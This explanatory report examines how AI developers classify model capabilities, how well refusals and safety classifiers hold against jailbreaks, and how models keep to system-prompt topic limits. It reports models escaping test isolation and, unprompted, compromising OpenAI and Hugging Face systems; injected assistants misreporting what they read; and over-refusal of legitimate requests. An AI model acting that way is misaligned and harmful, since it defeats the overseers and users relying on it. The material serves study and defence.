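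Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version came out in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" as abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no measures against it, so the definition doesn't count refusals. When a model reaches a level for misuse, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It bases the argument on threat modelling and red-teaming, and a governance body has to approve the safety case before general release. The framework is less explicit than OpenAI's about testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

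None of the three companies commits to a particular refusal rate. OpenAI comes closest, because it has to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but it can change that mark with each release.

### GPT-6 Astra is Critical and on general release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

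Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the browser test that Mythos 5.1 had passed in just over half of its runs. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so it built another set from 20 more recent flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a file.

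OpenAI classified Astra by what it could do with the right tools and access. The published benchmark results show what it can do with access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for cyberdefenders. The default product refuses advanced cyber requests, so an ordinary subscriber wouldn't get the same help.

Two days later OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classifies Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and describes it as the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. OpenAI allowed the release because it had concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, but the safeguards did not change the model's Critical classification.

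The safeguards also determined who could use which abilities. A small group of testers got access for advanced cyber work first, and Daybreak Blue customers were to follow. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

OpenAI based its decision to release Astra partly on a test in which the model refused 91.5% of requests that used cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals counted towards a model's classification, these results could have placed Astra below Sol, even though Astra is much better at writing exploits.

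According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the jailbreak tests measured the model's own refusals, without the classifiers that protect the product. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training, which helps to show whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks. In other tests, attackers could adapt over several turns, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt. These tests are sensible, but they don't show how many failures OpenAI would have tolerated before delaying the release again.

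Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the flagged action, but for an application developer who uses Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also covers the planned revision. OpenAI appears to have released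 Astra before publishing a new version.

OpenAI did slow down. It had already paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It continued the Astra work that met its new security controls and stopped the rest. The company could argue that it hadn't yet found Astra to be Critical, and that by the time it did, it had worked out which safeguards the model needed.

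*Path to Astra* briefly describes those safeguards. They must stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems, and detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. These aims are reasonable, but a standard would also specify how well the safeguards must achieve them. OpenAI was in effect writing its rules for Critical models while it prepared the first such model for release.

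OpenAI has since decided against a release as well. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Much of the post concerns containment, monitoring and whether models behave as intended, so the delay is weak evidence of how good refusals have to be.

### The danger of testing without safeguards

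Turning off refusals gives a better measurement of capability, but it can make the test dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being instructed to, attacked and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

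Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Turning safeguards off helps a developer avoid underestimating its model, but it also removes one protection against accidents.

It is better to keep testing without refusals and strengthen the safeguards around the tests. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation. It also monitors the models while they work, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. A developer that can't afford these safeguards probably shouldn't run the most dangerous tests itself.

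### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not its CB-2 threshold. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, where even a team with experts would benefit from the model's help and the damage could be far worse.

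A model at CB-1 needs strong protection against misuse and theft. In October 2024, while preparing the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic outlined its approach in a non-binding plan with four layers. It would tailor access to the type of customer, use classifiers to check prompts and answers in real time, then use slower monitoring to examine conversations in more depth, and run a rapid-response process to find and fix new jailbreaks. The plan also included security measures against theft of the parameters.

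The 2024 plan allowed Anthropic to relax the safeguards for a customer such as a vaccine laboratory, after checking the customer's trustworthiness and the benefits of its work. The laboratory would still use a CB-1 model.

Opus 5.5's refusals aren't the reason it stays below CB-2. If a later model could give an expert team substantial help with a novel weapon, Anthropic couldn't bring it below the threshold by training it to refuse.

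The word "treats" also matters because a developer can apply the safeguards for a threshold before proving that the model has reached that threshold. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in August. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about weapons, since the proof might otherwise come from an attack. But some customers may get refusals from a model that was never dangerous enough to need them.

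### The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice has a similar structure in its safety and security chapter, which is for providers of systemic-risk models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code.

A provider first has to test the model's full capability. The testers should match the skill and resources of realistic attackers, and should guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The provider then compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance, mainly by capability. Finally, it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may work less well than expected.

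Refusals count in that last decision only if they hold up under adversarial pressure. The Code's examples are jailbreaks and attacks that retrain the model. The provider must also take into account how it releases the model.

For example, a company might define a tier for models that can shut down a hospital's network. Its model does this in 30% of tests without safeguards and in 0.1% with them. The model belongs in that tier, but the company may find the remaining risk acceptable. If outside testers then find a jailbreak that raises the rate with safeguards to 20%, the tier stays the same, but the company has to reconsider whether it can keep offering the model.

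Tiers may also include a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and estimates of risk. A company could therefore try to count refusals by arguing that its model has a low propensity to help criminals. But the tier must still rest on capabilities, so this argument shouldn't be enough by itself to move a capable model to a lower tier.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. The framework follows the Code closely, with sections on identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

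OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company planned to deal with persuasion through its terms of service and monitoring instead. OpenAI still has to assess manipulation as a systemic risk under the Code. The Code therefore limits a company's freedom to choose which dangers it measures, even though the company still writes its own tiers.

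### Who checks the companies' grades?

The obvious objection to self-classification is that the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests, judges its own safeguards and earns money from the release. It can also change the rules. According to Fortune, OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. In April 2025 it decided that it could release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

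OpenAI's own conditions for that exception require it to acknowledge publicly that it is lowering its requirements, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI didn't cite the exception for Astra, but it alone would have decided whether it had met the conditions.

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It said the new wording would better match the threat it was concerned about. That may well be true, since thresholds written years in advance are often poor. But when a company changes a threshold shortly before a major release, outsiders have good reason to want the results under the old wording too.

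Even with fixed thresholds, the tests leave room for judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The tests can also be too weak. In 2024, the company disclosed that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

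The companies don't always classify their own models leniently. OpenAI gave Astra the highest level in its framework, delayed parts of its development and restricted a valuable product. Anthropic published its own mistakes. Leaving refusals out of the classification probably makes this honesty easier, because a company can admit that a model is dangerous and still release it with safeguards.

That is also why the judgement about safeguards most needs outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers. OpenAI's framework says the company may seek outside testing of its safeguards if it thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. OpenAI reports that internal and external testers tried to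 jailbreak Astra. The Code is stricter and generally requires independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a provider can't find qualified ones.

In November 2026, OpenAI also agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. Outsiders usually get much less access, and the organisations may well find problems that OpenAI missed. But none of them will focus mainly on whether a malicious user can get past the refusals.

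ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI that same week, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If the case goes to trial, a court, and not only evaluators invited by OpenAI, may get to examine how the company judged its own safeguards.

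## How well do refusals hold against deliberate attack?

Experts working for the UK government have got past the safeguards of every AI system they have tested, taking hours on the best-defended systems and minutes on others. A model whose safeguards are hard to get past on biological weapons can still be easy to attack on other subjects.

These results mostly concern models accessed through a website or API that the model developer controls, where the developer can add safety classifiers, watch for attacks and fix weaknesses. These defences also cover applications that other companies build through the API, such as those using GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's API.

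### What the figures measure

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 disguised requests for help with a chemical weapon and gets 10 harmful answers. The success rate per attempt is 1%, so the company could truthfully advertise that its model resisted 99% of attacks. But an attacker who can keep trying cares more about the chance of succeeding at least once, which is much higher than 1%.

Getting past a refusal once may not help an attacker much, though, because making a weapon takes many steps and someone without training needs correct, detailed help with most of them. Testers therefore count how many different dangerous questions a jailbreak gets a model to answer, and compare the answers with those from a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak does well on this measure because it works for a wide range of requests.

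Testers also record how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. This measures the effort of an attack more than its chance of success. It depends on the expert's skill and luck, and on whether an old jailbreak works on the new model.

The last measure is how often the safeguards block harmless requests. A chatbot that refused everything would get perfect scores on all the others.

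A model can improve on one measure of robustness and not on another. If a company blocks a hundred clumsy jailbreaks and misses one universal jailbreak, the model will score well on the share of attempts blocked, but an attacker who knows the universal one can still get most of what they want.

An attacker who jailbreaks a model may get much less accurate answers than it gives in normal use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy even less.

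### How small failure rates add up

If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, all the attempts fail about 37% of the time, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. With 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%.

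Real attempts are not independent. A jailbreak that has failed fifty times is probably one the model handles well, so the fifty-first try is less likely to work than the average attempt. Suppose half the jailbreaks in a test work 2% of the time and the other half never work, for an average success rate of 1%. If an attacker picks one at random and tries it 100 times, the chance that it works at least once is about 43%, compared with 63% if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success.

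An attacker's learning has the opposite effect, because a partial answer may show him what to change and so improve his later attempts. The company can also learn from the attempts and close his account. The formula's estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and its main use is to show why a small failure rate isn't reassuring when attackers can keep trying.

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, GPT-6 Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 59%. At those rates, ten independent tries would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time, and past Sol's more than 99% of the time. Astra is clearly better, but its advantage matters less against a persistent attacker. An attacker would also have to get past the classifiers.

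Companies can directly test how well refusals hold against persistent attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how the company's models do in the worst case as attackers get more attempts. OpenAI warns that the results vary more when the number of attempts is large, partly because the automated grader has to judge every attempt correctly, and a single mistake can look like a successful jailbreak.

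### What the UK institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models since 2023. Its staff act as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's rules. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The answers they got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

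The report also contains the best-known evidence of improvement. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known jailbreak. For the later one, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took over 7 hours.

Two systems are a small sample, and AISI doesn't name them. AISI also notes that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate the real risk, because it doesn't measure whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

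Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, calls hours "a pretty rough metric". In a talk published that same month, Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave examples of how much they vary:

| Comparison | Harder to attack | Easier to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | About 10 minutes |
| Same model, different subjects | About 5 hours for biological misuse | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
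| Recent models from different companies | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

The second row matters most for risk categories. A company could show that its model resists hours of questions about biological weapons, but this would be very poor evidence of how the model handles requests for help with fraud or cyberattacks. AISI found some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak. A law that lowered a model's category because of its refusals would have to specify which dangers the refusals had to cover.

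AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences. Some classifiers cover only one kind of misuse. Subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to defend. A company can block detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous without bothering many customers, but security staff often need the same information about software flaws as attackers.

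More capable models have not been much better at resisting attacks. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their robustness in a public attack competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies saw a slight tendency for more capable models to do better, but the effect was tiny compared with that of deliberate investment. A regulator therefore can't assume that a more dangerous model will also be better at refusing.

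The hours may understate how much the defences have improved, because the attackers have improved too. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. A system that took the team 7 hours to break in 2025 might have taken them much longer in 2023.

Automation could make expert hours a less useful measure of how hard a system is to attack. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching for jailbreaks, the difficulty of an attack depends more on computing power and on how many attempts the company allows. AISI's blog listed no second Trends Report by late October 2026, so the published comparison of expert hours is about a year old.

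Refusals can be useful even if experts can break every system. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Defenders can use that time to fix software or prepare for new threats. This is a good reason to require refusals, but a weaker reason to treat a model as if it lacked those abilities.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

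The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar trend. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the assessment found that technical safeguards were improving but people could still get around them, for example through prompt injection.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. Aikido, a security company, reproduces the report's chart of prompt-injection results for models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The attacks' success rate fell over that period, but many major models could still be compromised in relatively few attempts.

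OpenAI's later figures fit this trend. In its tests of known prompt injections aimed at search and other tools, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.423 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. These results are only indirect evidence about refusals, because the user is often the victim of a prompt injection but is the attacker in a jailbreak. A model could get much better at ignoring instructions on web pages and still help a user who asks it for malware.

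### Safety classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's tests of its "constitutional classifiers" show how much protection a safety classifier can add to trained refusals. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, has an AI model generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

The first large test used a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company whose programmes pay outsiders to find security flaws, to attack the prototype. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

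Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. The hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in over 30, so the choice of questions can change the result a lot.

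The scoring was imperfect too. Many of the best results came from long answers that earned points without giving much dangerous help. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that an error in the software around the classifier had let some text through after the classifier flagged it. This is a good reason to test the whole product as well as the classifier.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to sell. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Claude alone blocked 14% of them, and with the classifiers it blocked over 95%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers caused about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

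In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of the system by getting it to answer eight questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for the first five days. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The demonstration was easier to beat than a real product would have been. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have fixed weaknesses in a real product as people found them.

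By January 2026, Anthropic had a system that needed much less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at the company, compared four designs and again used outside testers from HackerOne. They counted a weakness as "high-risk" if a single jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | High-risk weaknesses | Test queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
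|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads answers together with questions | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious traffic | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity first, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, without finding a universal jailbreak. Its one high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find. The design needs little extra computation because the probe reuses calculations that the model makes anyway, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the more compute-intensive classifier. If the older design increased computation by roughly the 23.7% that Anthropic measured in 2025, the new one would increase it by less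 than 1%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than the savings. If the last design were no better than the oldest, testers would find at most one high-risk weakness in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time, even under the generous assumption that the queries were independent. Testers found 8 weaknesses in the three newer designs combined over almost a million queries, less than half the oldest design's rate. This is better evidence that the newer approach works, although Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards partway through.

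Anthropic measured the last design's 0.05% refusal rate on a month of real traffic. That rate includes every request the system flagged, harmless or not, so at most 500 in a million requests would be false alarms, compared with hundreds of thousands under the 2025 prototype. But the false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false refusals for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher could be wrongly refused much more often than the average suggests.

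Cyber safeguards have become stricter for some users. OpenAI says its safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its earlier models. It acknowledges that they interfere with harmless work, and lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### What layers and monitoring add

A company can combine trained refusals with classifiers, so an attacker has to get past both. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each on a random tenth of the requests from their first test. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these requests, and one with refusal training to about 14%. Adding a classifier that checks the questions reduced the figure to 2%, and adding a second that checks the answers reduced it to 0.5%.

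The sample partly explains why trained refusals look almost useless here. The testers had written these requests to get past a model that already had refusal training. Many had also changed their questions so much that even the unguarded model gave them little useful information. Trained refusals would be much more effective against an ordinary user who simply asks for a bomb recipe.

Layers help most when they fail in different ways. If trained refusals and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. If both miss the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and a classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

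OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals, tested without other safeguards, were about as robust as GPT-5.5's. The main additions were outside the refusal training, including classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. For Astra, OpenAI also reports better training against jailbreaks, including in longer interactions. The International AI Safety Report (2025) noted in its November update that developers were layering safeguards in this way to limit the damage when one fails.

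Monitoring can connect requests that look harmless one at a time, which a single refusal can't do. OpenAI uses automated systems to look for dangerous patterns across conversations. Anthropic says it investigates users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers.

Closing an attacker's account can greatly reduce the number of attempts they get. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can try 100 times succeeds about 63% of the time, but one whose account the company closes after 10 attempts succeeds only about 10% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the attacker can easily open another account or already knows a jailbreak that doesn't trigger the company's classifiers.

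Monitoring also helps after a refusal has failed. Building a weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack usually requires many answers, so the company may be able to intervene before the attacker has them all.

### Why a good result at release may not last

When a company reports that testers found no universal jailbreak before release, it shows only that those testers didn't find one in the time they had. Testers put a serious effort into Anthropic's 2026 test, spending 1,736 hours on it, but 1,000 members of the public would exceed that total in one evening if each spent two hours attacking the product.

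Different testers can also reach different results on the same system. In the bounty programme for Anthropic's third design, nobody found a jailbreak that made the system answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Their result, which Anthropic disclosed in a footnote, is more informative than another thousand hours of testing by the original group might have been.

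Fable 5 had been tested for thousands of hours by the time Amazon found the much narrower bypass, within days of the release. Attackers also share jailbreaks, so the second person to use one may need only minutes, however long it took to find.

Tests of a product also give less assurance about later versions if the company loosens a classifier to reduce false alarms or connects the model to new tools. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on a chatbot with fixed questions and left open how well the classifiers would work in other settings.

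Changes can also make a product safer. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It promised to continue automated attacks after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest the jailbreaks people report. A developer that does this well may have a more robust product six months after release than on the first day, even if attackers have found several universal jailbreaks in the meantime.

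## Do models keep to the topic limits that application developers set?

Recent models usually keep to the topic limits that application developers set in the system prompt when a user asks an off-topic question directly, but many answer if the user disguises the question as part of the assistant's job. Users can go off topic by accident, so failures matter even when nobody is attacking the product.

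Medical advice is a good test case because software that gives it may be a medical device, which must meet much stricter rules than an assistant that books appointments.

### How a system prompt limits topics

Suppose a clinic builds a website assistant on another company's model. The clinic writes a system prompt telling the model to book, move and cancel appointments and to refuse medical questions. The model receives this prompt together with the patient's message and generates a reply based on both. Unless the clinic adds a filter, nothing else checks whether the reply follows the prompt.

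The model therefore has to interpret the rule for every message. A patient might write that he has had chest pain since lunch and would like an appointment tomorrow. This is a booking request, but the right answer depends on whether he needs an ambulance. A model that interprets its instructions narrowly might offer him a 10 a.m. appointment. A more sensible model would tell him to call emergency services, which is arguably medical advice. The clinic can write an exception for emergencies, but it can't anticipate every message.

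A technical restriction would work whatever the patient wrote. If the clinic replaced the chat box with a calendar, nobody could get a drug dose from it. If the clinic never connected the assistant to patient records, the assistant couldn't reveal them. The clinic uses an instruction because it wants software that handles ordinary language, but such software can also misinterpret the instruction.

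### How models learn whose instructions come first

A model has to learn that the system prompt outranks the user, and the model developer can teach it this with examples in which the two conflict. In one example, the system prompt limits the model to bookings, and the user tells it to forget that and explain a blood test. Training then rewards the model for keeping to bookings. The training also needs examples in which the user's request is allowed, or the model may learn to refuse too much.

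McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, credit Wallace and colleagues with formalising this ranking as the "instruction hierarchy". They also list researchers' attempts to strengthen it, such as training models to ignore instructions inside documents, or marking, inside the model, each piece of text with its type of source. OpenAI's Model Spec uses such a ranking.

The ranking helps only when the model detects a conflict between instructions. A model can correctly rank the clinic's instructions above the patient's and still misjudge whether "Should I skip breakfast before my blood test?" is a medical question.

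### Plain and disguised questions

For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 assistants with one job each, including a medical scheduler and helpers for banking and human resources. Each system prompt described the job, listed allowed and forbidden behaviour, warned against manipulation and gave a stock reply for off-topic questions. These prompts were much more thorough than a one-line instruction to stick to appointments.

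In English, the researchers gave each assistant 50 questions within its job and 3,351 exam questions outside it. They then had another model rewrite the exam questions to look job-related without changing their meaning. The original exam questions reasonably approximate accidental misuse, and the rewritten ones approximate a deliberate attack.

They tested 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. The table gives some of the English results.

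| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

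GPT-5 rarely answered plain off-topic questions, but it answered about one in three disguised ones. Llama-3.3 answered nearly all the disguised questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern to GPT-5, so developers can't assume that a model that resists disguised questions will also refuse plain ones.

The first column shows that GPT-4o mini, which otherwise looks safe, refused about 35% of the questions it was supposed to answer. If a clinic received 1,000 ordinary booking requests a day, a model with that refusal rate would turn away about 350, while Claude Opus 4.1 would turn away about two.

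The test probably makes a medical topic limit look easier to follow than it is. Exam questions on mathematics have little to do with booking appointments, and the test included an on-topic question only if three people agreed that it was on topic. This removed borderline questions, which patients often ask.

The researchers also tried adding a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to go back to the system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of on-topic ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, also refused far more disguised questions, but its acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. An application developer has to test such a change on its own model before relying on it.

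### Newer models and tools

McCauley, Kan and Martin work for HiddenLayer, a security company with a commercial interest in weaknesses like these. They ran 32 model configurations five times each on 2,688 scenarios. Instructions conflicted in 2,323 of them, and the other 365 tested whether the models could do the task without a conflict.

When the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. For limits on topics and opinions, the average was 93.8%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both kept to these limits almost 98% of the time, while Qwen 3 235B did so 72.6% of the time. Most of the requests were not disguised as Lei and colleagues' were, so the two sets of results are compatible.

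The wording of the system prompt greatly affected compliance. In 99 matched scenarios covering several kinds of rule, compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. It fell to 85.0% when the model also had to refuse in prescribed words, partly because a model that kept the rule but used the wrong words now counted as failing. A clinic that needs to show patients an exact message should probably have ordinary software display it.

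When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, models passed 96.6% of the tests. Wrongful refusals could account for some of the remaining 3.4%, along with other mistakes.

Limits on tools were less reliable than limits on topics. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. Disconnecting the clinic's assistant from patient records would work much better than telling it not to open them.

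Tools also expose the assistant to prompt injection. In one simulation, a health support assistant read a ticket containing a hidden instruction. Across all tests of this kind, models resisted the hidden instruction 69.6% of the time. They refused to close other people's tickets 94.0% of the time, but resisted instructions to misreport what they had read only 45.4% of the time. A false test result could harm a patient more than a closed ticket. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every hidden instruction in the test, so this weakness is avoidable.

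### What happens in long conversations?

McCauley and colleagues used only one user message per scenario, although a model could make several tool calls in response. Real patients write back.

In a small experiment with the human-resources helper, Lei and colleagues gave each model a disguised off-topic question it was likely to answer, then tested it again. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral (24B) still refused nearly every plain question, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. One accidental failure may therefore make the next more likely, because the model now has an off-topic answer in the conversation to imitate. All five models tested were open-weight, and the best closed models may be more resistant to this effect.

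Other tests of persistence are also short. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) uses two-turn conversations in which the user contradicts the system prompt both times. The paper treats this as sustained pressure, though a worried patient could easily write twenty messages.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) makes a different criticism, that most tests use simple rules that bear little resemblance to real guardrails. Its own test set uses system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, with 239 handwritten cases, half of them multi-turn. But answers are harder to grade when the rules are realistic. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which simulates company chatbots under several policies at once, warns that even strong human annotators find the answers difficult to judge and that error rates depend on which model does the grading. A claim that an assistant keeps to its limits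 "95% of the time" therefore means little without the test questions and the grading rules.

### When is medical software a device?

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. Congress excluded some decision-support software from this definition in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026.

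The exclusion has four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

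A tool for patients fails the third condition. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, though under other policies it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. A tool for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning and may accept the answer.

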